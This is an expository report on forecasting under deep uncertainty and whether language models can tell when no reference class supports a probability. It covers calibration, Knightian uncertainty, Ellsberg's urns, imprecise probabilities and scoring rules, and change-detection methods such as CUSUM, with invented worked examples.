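# Can language models recognize when a situation lies outside any reference class they could be calibrated on?

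## What it means for a situation to have no usable reference class

A probability forecast, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults, is usually based on a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The forecaster estimates the probability from how often the event happened in those cases. A weather service has records of thousands of days with similar conditions, and a bank has records of thousands of borrowers. Some events have no usable reference class, either because nobody has records of comparable cases or because conditions have changed too much for the existing records to apply.

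Language models will produce a probability in all of these cases if a user asks for one. It is much less clear that they can recognize when no comparable cases support it.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid describes checking rain forecasts by taking all the days given a probability close to 30% and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. Here is an invented record of three forecasters over the same 100 days, 50 of them rainy.

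| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Ana | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Ana | 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Ben | 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Cleo | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Ana is calibrated. Ben is overconfident, since rain comes only 70% of the time when he says 90%. Cleo says 50% every single day and is perfectly calibrated too, though nobody could plan a picnic by her. (Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain.)

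Suppose Ana says 90% one day and it stays dry. That doesn't show she was wrong, because her record should contain about four such days, and it contains four. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, so calibration is a property of a set of forecasts rather than of any single forecast.

Whether a forecaster is calibrated also depends on which days are checked. In Dawid's version, the checker may choose any set of days, as long as the choice of each day uses only what was known beforehand, and then compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain on those days. A forecaster can pass on the full hundred days but fail on the days that follow a rainy day. Likewise, a forecaster who was calibrated for ninety days but has been miscalibrated since the climate shifted may still look reasonably well calibrated over all hundred.

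### One case, many classes

Even with plentiful records, someone still has to decide which cases are comparable. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a philosophers' example about a rodeo where 99% of the people got in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred, who is at the rodeo, is both Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class, and he is the only person there in the class that fits him best, Canadian former Boy Scouts.

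This is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the rival interpretations, including the one that equates probability with personal degree of belief, also face versions of it.

A life insurer estimating the chance that a customer named Alice dies within a year could insist on past customers identical to her in every respect, but would find none. Relaxing the criteria adds cases but makes them less like Alice. Roth and Tolbert point out that machine learning does not remove this trade-off, because training a model amounts to finding the groupings automatically.

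If two models disagree about a large number of people, those people form a reference class of their own, and outcomes in that class will show that at least one model is wrong. This test needs many cases and a fixed distribution from which to keep sampling them, so it can't help with a single prediction or protect against a change in the distribution.

Alfred's problem is that he belongs to too many reference classes. A situation has no *usable* reference class when every class large enough to yield a frequency is either too unlike the case or out of date. This is a matter of degree, and the question of degree was already contentious a century ago.

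### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgments by what class of instances, if any, supports them. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance that a building burns can't be calculated that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither. For such judgments, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

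Knight used "risk" for cases where the probabilities can be measured and "uncertainty" for the rest. In his example, a champagne producer faces only risk, because a steady proportion of bottles burst and the loss can be treated as an ordinary cost. This report follows Knight in using "risk" for cases where well-founded probabilities are available. It uses "deep uncertainty", which many writers call Knightian uncertainty, for cases where no single probability is well founded.

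Knight conceded that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so a loose enough idea of similarity will always produce a reference class. One could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. One can also build a class from a person's past judgments on all sorts of matters, and Knight thought people constantly rely on such classes. A test that pools thousands of unrelated forecasting questions builds this kind of class for a language model. It gives a fair estimate of the model's error rate on further questions like those in the pool, but little evidence about its error rate on a question unlike any of them.

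Knight concedes, awkwardly for his own distinction, that a person making a single decision acts the same way whether the uncertainty is measurable or not. A manufacturer has to decide whether to build, and treats a hunch as if it were a frequency. This raises the question of why it matters whether a forecaster can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

John Maynard Keynes supplied part of an answer the same year in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing white is one half from either urn, but the evidence has more weight for the known urn. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes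 also described this in terms of frequencies, saying that weight increases when one can replace a reference class with a narrower class inside it.

The urns also illustrate the difference between first-order uncertainty, which is about the outcome, such as the colour of the ball, and second-order uncertainty, which is about which probabilities to assign, such as when the contents of the urn are unknown. Weight matters to how people should act because someone with little evidence can often do something other than bet, such as gather more evidence. However, Keynes could find no principle for when to stop gathering evidence, and he doubted that his theory of weight had much practical significance.

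Keynes sounded surer in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) than he had sixteen years earlier. He contrasted roulette and life expectancy, which are hardly uncertain in his sense, with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote of the war and the copper price, "We simply do not know". He added that people in this position tend to assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. A forecaster makes the same assumption by continuing to quote an old frequency after the world has changed.

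### Four situations behind one number

Someone could answer "50%" to each of these invented questions, for quite different reasons.

| Question | Situation | What stands behind "50%" |
|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | A well-understood random event | A known mechanism and endless past tosses |
| Did a certain small town have over 5,000 inhabitants at the last census? | A fact the model does not know but others do | The model's own ignorance, which a lookup would cure |
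| Will the 8:15 bus, on time half the days last year, be on time tomorrow, when its route changes? | A familiar process that has changed | A year of records from a route that no longer exists |
| Will the first town on Mars declare independence within fifty years of its founding? | An event with no comparable precedent | Some distant analogies with colonies on Earth |

The change in the bus route is a regime change, which means that the process generating outcomes has changed and past frequencies are no longer a guide. Statisticians call this a structural break. It is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a system was built or calibrated on and the data it now receives.

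The standard vocabulary in machine learning distinguishes only two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coin, is randomness that more knowledge would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the census figure, comes from missing knowledge, so learning more would reduce it.

They work less well for the bus. Its uncertainty is epistemic, because a few weeks of records from the new route will reduce it. But a statistical model fitted to last year's records has plenty of data, so it will attribute nearly all the remaining variation to chance and show little epistemic uncertainty just when it is least reliable. In a sharper result of this sort, Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability and updates on each day's outcome must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however strong the evidence to the contrary. If the forecaster's assumptions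 don't already include the possibility of a new route, updating will not add it.

The uncertainty in the Mars question is neither clearly epistemic nor clearly aleatoric. It could be called epistemic because knowledge is missing, but nobody else has that knowledge and no study would supply it soon. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that the distinction makes sense only relative to a model of analysis, since even a coin toss becomes epistemic for someone who can measure the coin's physical state. They propose to count uncertainty as epistemic if the available experiments could reduce it. That rule is sensible for deciding when to ask a clarifying question, but it puts the Mars question in the same category as an ordinary coin toss, because no experiment is available for either.

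Specialists also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner who has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses would say the learner's uncertainty is at its maximum, while those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses would say it is close to its minimum. A third group defines it as distance from the training data, which is the closest of the three to the idea of lying outside a reference class. This measure would probably flag the Mars example but could easily miss the bus example, because tomorrow's 8:15 looks on paper like every other 8:15.

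### How a language model expresses uncertainty, and how researchers score it

A language model can show uncertainty in several ways, most of which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues survey. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher can see how much it gave to an answer such as "yes". A researcher can also ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary, preferably after grouping those that differ only in wording. The model can also state its confidence as a number, use words such as "probably", or abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer. Developers can impose abstention by discarding answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold, a method called selective prediction.

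Most of this work measures total uncertainty. A token probability of one half could come from the question about the coin or the one about Mars. Models can express more in words, and Kirchhof and colleagues want them to explain why they are uncertain and what information would help.

Researchers grade numerical forecasts with proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this condition as $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$, which means that for someone who believes $Q$, the expected penalty for reporting $Q$ is no greater than for reporting any other $P$. Three such rules recur in forecasting research, and a lower score is better in each.

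- **Brier score**, for a yes-or-no event with stated probability $p$ and outcome $y$ (1 if it happens, 0 if not): $(p-y)^2$.
- **Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)**, for a numerical outcome $y$, where $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$: $\int (F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\})^2\,dx$.
- **Pinball loss**, for a value $q$ that the outcome should fall below with probability $\alpha$: $(\mathbf{1}\{y<q\}-\alpha)(q-y)$.

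The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.9$, each unit by which the outcome exceeds $q$ adds 0.9 to the pinball loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) shows that the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over every threshold, and also twice the pinball loss averaged over every level $\alpha$.

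*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes Prophet Arena, a test of language models as forecasters, averages the Brier score over all events. For the rain record above, Ana's average is 0.122. Ben and Cleo tie at 0.25, although Ben's forecasts contain information and Cleo's contain none, because Ben's overconfidence worsens his score by exactly as much as his skill improves it.

As in Cleo's case, the Brier score can't distinguish a forecaster who thinks an event is as likely as heads on a fair coin from one who has no idea how likely it is. If both forecast 50%, both score 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Some theorists would let the forecaster state a range or a set of probabilities instead (an imprecise probability).

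### Detecting, acting and reporting

Suppose a user gives a model last year's records for the 8:15 bus, along with a notice that the route changes tomorrow, and asks how likely the bus is to be on time. The model *detects* that the reference class has failed if its answers or internal workings reliably differ between this request and the same request without the notice. It *acts* on the failure if that difference changes its forecast or decision. It might move away from last year's figure, widen its range of arrival times, or advise the user to catch an earlier bus. It *reports* the failure if it tells the user that last year's records no longer apply.

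A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might mention the new route and still quote last year's 50%. Or it might change its number without saying so, leaving the user to assume that a year of records supports it. An experimenter who looks only at the Brier score of the final number would miss both problems.

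## Does deep uncertainty need more than one number?

The chance of drawing white is 50% for both of Keynes's urns, but the evidence has more weight for the urn whose contents are known. Economists, statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person may treat the two urns differently. Bayesians hold that a person's beliefs should fit a single probability distribution, which changes as evidence arrives, while their critics think someone with poor evidence should have a range or a set of probabilities.

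### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg posed the puzzle as a pair of choices in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn.

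No probability for the unknown urn fits these answers. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. The same person seems to think this about black too, yet every ball is red or black. Knight had assumed that anyone forced to bet on such an urn would treat the colours as equally likely.

Ellsberg's other problem uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

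| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often preferred I to II, and IV to III. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires $r > b$. Preferring IV to III requires $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$. These two requirements contradict each other whatever the size of the prize.

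These answers violate a rule that the statistician L. J. Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount when yellow comes out, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets III and IV are I and II with $100 added for yellow, so anyone who prefers I should also prefer III.

Ellsberg admitted that his evidence was informal. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, stuck to Savage's axioms. Others thought over the conflict between the axioms and their choices and decided to keep their choices. Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg last asked him. People still tended to avoid the unknown urn after imagining a sample of two red and two black balls from it. Many would accept slightly worse odds, 49 winning balls in 100, to draw from the known urn.

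Ellsberg attributed the pattern to what he called ambiguity, which depends on how much information someone has about the probabilities, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. Ambiguity can be high even when someone has plenty of information, if that information may not be relevant, as with last year's records for the rerouted 8:15 bus.

### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley proposed representing such beliefs with a set of probabilities, called a credal set. For Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probability of red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A credal set can also contain only a few separate values. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin outside a factory that makes only trick coins, some of which land heads a quarter of the time and the others three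 quarters of the time. The natural belief about heads is the set {1/4, 3/4}, since the factory makes no coins with a bias in between.

A bet no longer has a single expected value if the probabilities form a set. Here are the lowest and highest expected winnings for the three-colour urn.

| Bet | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| I | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| II | $0 | $66.67 |
| III | $33.33 | $100 |
| IV | $66.67 | $66.67 |

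The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the maxmin rule, which picks the bet whose lowest expected value is highest. It picks I over II and IV over III, as most people do.

Levi's rule is more permissive. It allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, so it allows both bets in each pair. A person may then use a further test, such as maxmin, to choose between them. Walley's rule rules out an option only if some alternative does better under every probability in the set, so it also allows both bets in each pair.

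Ellsberg thought that maxmin alone would waste whatever evidence a person had. He suggested taking a weighted average of a bet's expected value under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected value, with more weight on the best estimate the more the person trusts it. If the best estimate is 1/3 for each colour and its weight is one quarter, bet I is worth $33.33 and bet II $8.33, while bet III is worth $41.67 and bet IV $66.67. As evidence accumulates, the weight approaches one and the rule becomes ordinary expected value.

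He also noticed that the rule favours familiar courses of action, because people trust their estimates of how those will turn out. He warned that this trust may rest on ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". A person who applied the rule without noticing the bus's new route would confidently choose the bus.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that a single distribution already separates knowledge from ignorance, as long as it covers the possible probabilities as well as the outcomes. Suppose someone is unsure how often a coin lands heads. A Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ is a common way to describe this second-order uncertainty. The probability of heads on the next toss is $a/(a+b)$. Each head adds one to $a$, and each tail adds one to $b$.

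Beta(1,1) treats every possible bias as equally likely. Beta(500,500) puts nearly all its weight on biases between 47% and 53%, which suits someone who has seen the coin flipped many times.

| Probability of | Beta(1,1) | Beta(500,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Heads on the next toss, after 8 heads in 10 | 0.75 | 0.503 |

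The figures in the last row are 9/12 and 508/1010. Both people start at 50%, but ten tosses change one person's estimate a lot and the other's very little. They also disagree about some bets before seeing any tosses, as the middle row shows.

They would also pay different amounts for evidence. If they could watch one toss and then bet on either side of the coin, the person with Beta(1,1) would expect to win two times in three, while the person with Beta(500,500) would expect to win barely more than half the time. This partly explains why the weight of evidence matters, which Keynes had struggled to explain.

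The reply does not reproduce the choices that Ellsberg's respondents made. For a single draw with no chance to learn, a Bayesian who thinks the two colours equally likely is indifferent between the urns and regards paying extra for the known one as a mistake. It also needs a prior (the distribution a person starts with), and someone who knows nothing about a coin has no obvious way to choose a prior. Beta(½,½), another standard choice, gives 0.773 instead of 0.75 after the same ten tosses.

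Hájek argues that Bayesians can avoid the reference class problem by treating the prior as a personal degree of belief only if nothing constrains that belief. But if anyone's number is as good as anyone else's, it is hard to see why the number should guide action. A theory of probability that specifies which beliefs the evidence supports must also specify which features of the case count as evidence, and this brings back the reference class problem.

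A more serious limitation is that every calculation in the table assumes the coin has one fixed bias. Suppose somebody swaps the coin for a trick one, and it lands heads in 90 of the next 100 flips. The person with Beta(500,500) now has Beta(590,510) and forecasts a 53.6% chance of heads. The standard deviation of the distribution has fallen from 0.0158 to 0.0150, so the person is slightly more certain of a forecast that is badly wrong.

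As with the new bus route, a Bayesian can allow for the coin being swapped only after thinking of that possibility. Using a set of probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty, because a set in which every model assumes a fixed bias also leaves out the swap.

### Can someone with a range make sensible decisions?

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even where a range seems more natural. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and natural to say something like 10% to 80%.

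His argument uses two bets on some statement $H$, offered one straight after the other to a person who knows that both are coming.

- **Bet A** loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is foolish. A person with a single probability never refuses both, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. But for someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Levi's rule therefore permits refusing each bet when it is offered, and maxmin recommends refusing each one when applied to the bets separately.

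This person could evaluate every bet using the midpoint of the range, 45%. But Elga points out that a ticket paying $100 if $H$ is true would then be worth exactly $45 to them, and anyone who finds an exact probability absurd here should find an exact price just as absurd.

The argument is weaker against maxmin than it looks. A maxmin bettor who looks ahead sees that after accepting A they would also accept B, which guarantees $5, whereas after refusing A they would refuse B and end with nothing. So the bettor accepts both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against Elga, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

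Levi's rule is harder to defend. It lets someone refuse A because $H$ might be likely, then refuse B a moment later because $H$ might be unlikely. Levi accepted this consequence. Elga finds it irrational but concedes that he has no further argument for this.

The dispute is about how to act on a range. A forecaster who reports to someone else doesn't have to settle it, because they can still use a range like "10% to 80%" to show that person how little the evidence supports.

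### When learning something widens the range

The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection, known as dilation. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement $q$ is true, so your probability for it is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "$q$" and "not $q$" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. You toss the coin and it lands showing "$q$".

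The coin has now landed heads if and only if $q$ is true, so your probabilities for heads and for $q$ must be equal. Updating every probability in your set leaves $q$ at 0 to 1, and your probability for heads widens from exactly 50% to the same range. The same would have happened if the coin had shown "not $q$", so you knew before the toss that your probability for heads would soon range from 0 to 1, even though you know the coin is fair. White thinks this is absurd and concludes that your probability for $q$ should have been 50% all along.

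James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, accepts dilation as the right response. Considering the reference class makes his position easier to accept. Half of all tosses of a fair coin land heads. But among repeated tosses with the same $q$ that land showing "$q$", either all are heads or none are, and you have no idea which. Seeing "$q$" puts the toss in this narrower class, whose frequency of heads you don't know. Keynes said that a narrower class adds weight to the evidence, and this example shows that it can also leave a person unable to give a figure.

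Dilation still has a drawback. A person who keeps to the whole range after such a toss gives up a 50% estimate that would have been well calibrated over many tosses with different statements, since about half of those tosses would land heads whatever the statements were.

### Paying for an honest range

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no fully satisfactory score does the same for ranges of probabilities. Their result does not apply to a range of *outcomes*, such as a 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature. That interval comes from a single probability distribution, and pinball loss can score both ends of it.

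Suppose a forecast is a range of probabilities, and the score uses whichever end is closer to the truth. The penalty is then $(1-\text{upper end})^2$ if the event happens and $(\text{lower end})^2$ if it doesn't, so answering "0 to 1" always gets a perfect score. To stop this, the scorer can add a penalty of $c$ times the width of the range.

The range 0.25 to 0.75 scores $1/16 + c/2$ whether or not the event happens, and the single figure 0.5 always scores $1/4$. If $c$ is above 3/8, someone who honestly holds the range scores better by reporting 0.5. (Seidenfeld and colleagues use $c = 1$, which gives 9/16 against 1/4.) If $c$ is below 3/8, someone who knows the coin is fair scores better by reporting the range. At exactly 3/8 the two answers tie, so the score gives neither person a reason to be honest.

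The general proof rests on several assumptions, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler state in a slightly broader form. The penalty must be a single number that depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and similar forecasts must get similar penalties. Honesty must be better than any other policy. If one forecast is acceptable, any other that scores at least as well whatever the outcome must also be acceptable.

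Giving up any of these conditions has drawbacks. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that allowing sudden jumps in the score would help only if it jumped almost everywhere, and that infinite penalties don't help at all. They would rather let honesty be one of several equally good policies. But under their other conditions, every such score gives a range the same value as some single probability inside it. A score based on midpoints, for instance, gives "0 to 1" the same value as "0.5". They report that Joyce would instead give up measuring the accuracy of a range with one number.

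Seidenfeld and colleagues get around this problem by using two scores, one for each end of the forecaster's probability range. A forecaster who reports $x$ as the lower end receives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $1+x^2$ if it doesn't. At probability $p$, the expected penalty is $1 + x^2 - 2xp$. This is largest at the lowest $p$ in the forecaster's range, so a forecaster who follows maxmin does best by reporting that lowest value. A mirror-image score does the same for the upper end.

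Adding the two scores brings the problem back. A person with no idea would get a penalty of 2 for the honest answer, "0 to 1", but only 1.5 for claiming 0.5. The scores have to stay separate, with the score for one end used only to break ties on the other. That rules out averaging them for a leaderboard or combining them into a single reward for training a language model.

Another approach is to keep an ordinary proper score and ask people which single forecasts they would find acceptable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that the answer depends on how people make decisions. Someone who follows Levi's rule names exactly the probabilities in the set, so the finder of the trick coin answers 1/4 and 3/4. Under Walley's rule, they also name every probability in between. Someone who follows maxmin names a single number,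 which under the Brier score is 50% if the range contains it and otherwise the end closest to 50%. With Elga's range of 10% to 80%, they would therefore answer 50%, as they would for a fair coin.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) examines the case where forecasters can communicate with the people who use their forecasts, but it still describes suitable scoring rules as lacking. For now, anyone who grades ranges with a single number should expect the grading to push the ranges in a direction unrelated to the evidence.

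### What human forecasters have shown

Precise probabilities can be useful even for political events that many people would call unique. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts into coarse categories, like those expressed by "likely" and "very unlikely", made them less accurate, so the forecasters' exact numbers contained information that the rounding removed.

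The economists John Kay and Mervyn King are much more skeptical of such numbers in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). In one of their examples, advisers meeting before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound gave President Obama widely differing probabilities that bin Laden was there. Obama called it fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know, and that he was right to decide without pretending to know.

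Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, has a more technical objection. Tournament questions are usually about whether something will happen, but losses depend on how bad it is. If a loss exceeds $x$ million dollars with probability $x^{-k}$ for every $x$ above 1, then its average size once it has passed some threshold is $k/(k-1)$ times that threshold. This is 1.5 times for $k=3$ but 11 times for $k=1.1$, and for $k$ of 1 or less the average is infinite. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on whether losses will pass a threshold and still not know how much money to set aside.

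Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the team that won the tournament, replied with Yunzi Lu in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They argue that improving probability estimates and preparing for extreme events are complementary. That seems right, within limits. A good forecast of whether a bank will fail is useful even if it doesn't determine how large the bank's reserves should be.

The tournament evidence counts heavily against the idea that a number for a one-off event carries no information. It counts less against ranges, because rounding a forecast discards information, while an honest range adds information about the evidence behind the forecast. The tournament questions also had outcomes listed in advance and mostly short deadlines, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other questions. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum post, argues that situations lie on a continuum from those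 with a good basis for probabilities to those with almost none. If so, exact numbers may gradually become less useful as questions become less like those in the tournament, with no clear point at which to stop giving them.

### Questions whose answer nobody has thought of

All of these proposals start from a list of possible outcomes. Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) gives an example where the list is incomplete. Someone two hundred years ago wonders whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They consider every science they know and every future science they can imagine, but never think of computer science.

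Other questions go wrong because their terms stop fitting the world. Ngo imagines a person a century ago asking whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years, without considering futures in which all humans are digital or heavily genetically engineered. "How heavy is phlogiston?" has no answer because phlogiston doesn't exist.

Ngo suggests answers of the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", where Z covers flaws and gaps that the forecaster can't identify. He admits that people often count Z as "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof, which is unprincipled. It also causes misunderstandings. Two people may agree that they see very few ways to avoid a catastrophe from AI, yet one reports a 90% chance of catastrophe and the other 50%, because they make different allowances for their own blind spots.

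A Bayesian could object that Z is just a probability for "something else". Reserving some probability for it is better than reserving none, but that probability is hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of each new observation under every hypothesis, and "a science I have not thought of" makes no predictions. One reader of Ngo's post recommended naming the circumstances in which one's model would fail, and another replied that this could miss the unknown unknowns.

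Ngo would estimate Z from evidence about the model behind the forecast, such as how long the forecaster has studied the subject and how many of their predictions have succeeded. A track record, like Knight's classes of past judgments, helps only if the new question resembles the earlier ones.

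## What statistical theory says can be detected

Someone who suspects that a coin might be swapped for a trick one can keep tossing it and watch for a change in how often it lands heads. Statisticians have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1920s, at first for quality control in factories, and have proved limits on how quickly it can detect a change. These limits apply to any system that relies on the same observations, including a language model.

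### Evidence of a change builds up slowly

Suppose a train is late on 5% of mornings until an unannounced timetable change, and on 20% afterward. A passenger knows both rates but not the date of the change. A late train is four times as likely after the change, and a punctual one is slightly less likely (80% against 95%). Statisticians measure this evidence by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, in units called nats. A late train adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence for a change, and a punctual one subtracts 0.17.

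CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a test that E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of this evidence and never lets it fall below zero. Otherwise a long punctual spell would build up a deficit that hides a later change. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, write the rule as

$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\},$$

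where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of the observation $x_n$ before and after the change. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ passes a threshold. Here is an invented run that starts just after the timetable changes.

| Morning | Train | Evidence (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | Late | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 to 5 | On time | −0.17 each | 0.87 |
| 6 | Late | +1.39 | 2.26 |
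| 7 and 8 | On time | −0.17 each | 1.91 |
| 9 | Late | +1.39 | 3.30 |

With a threshold of 3.00, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20, the alarm goes off on the ninth morning. Reaching that threshold usually takes about 21 mornings after the change, because each morning adds an average of 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14 nats.

Three late trains in eight mornings can also happen under the old rate, in which case the alarm is false. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Halme and Koivunen show that with a threshold of $b$, false alarms are on average at least $e^b$ observations apart.

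| Threshold | Mornings between false alarms (at least) | Mornings to detect the change (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 20 | 21 |
| 4.61 | 100 | 33 |
| 6.91 | 1,000 | 49 |
| 9.21 | 10,000 | 66 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 16 more mornings. Lorden proved in 1971 that the worst-case delay of any test must grow at this rate as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides later proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay possible.

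The delay depends on the size of the change. A test designed for a jump from 5% to 50% reaches a likelihood ratio of 20 in about four mornings, but one designed for a rise from 5% to 10% needs about 145. More informative observations also shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up, using 33 measurements for each token. Each token supplies an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence, so the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens when false alarms are limited to one every hundred tokens.

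A likelihood ratio of 20 means a 95% chance of a change only if a change was as likely as not beforehand. If the passenger initially gave it a 1% chance, the same evidence raises that to only 17%. Reaching 95% would require a ratio of about 1,900, which would take about 54 mornings to accumulate. Shiryaev's Bayesian version of the test, which Halme and Koivunen also describe, accounts for this starting probability by giving every morning a small prior chance of being the first under the new timetable.

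The passenger also had to specify the change in advance, because the calculation uses the new rate of 20% from the start. If the rate rose to 10% instead, the running total would still tend to drift down, and only a chance cluster of late trains would set off the alarm. If trains were late as often as before, but by an hour instead of five minutes, the test would miss the change. Halme and Koivunen point out that people seldom know exactly what the data will look like after a change. A test can search over a family of possibilities, but detection gets harder as the number of unknown quantities grows.

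### Forecasting when the old data may have expired

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that doesn't need the new rate in advance. After each observation, it updates the probability of every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change.

1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new observation was, using only the data from that run.
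2. Multiply the probability of each run length by that likelihood.
3. Move a fraction $H$ of each result, called the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, which means that a change has just happened. The rest stays with the old run, which is now one observation longer.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
5. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts from all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

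If changes happen every 250 observations on average, $H$ is 1/250. Suppose the train was late on 10 of 200 mornings and then on 4 of the next 10, and that every lateness rate is equally likely after a change. For simplicity, we compare only two run lengths, one in which nothing has changed and one in which the timetable changed ten mornings ago. The pattern of the last ten mornings is about 48 times as likely if the timetable changed. The chance that the next train is late is 7% if nothing changed and 42% if the timetable changed.

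| Average gap between changes | Probability that the timetable changed | Forecast of a late train |
|---|---|---|
| 250 mornings | 16% | 13% |
| 50 mornings | 50% | 24% |

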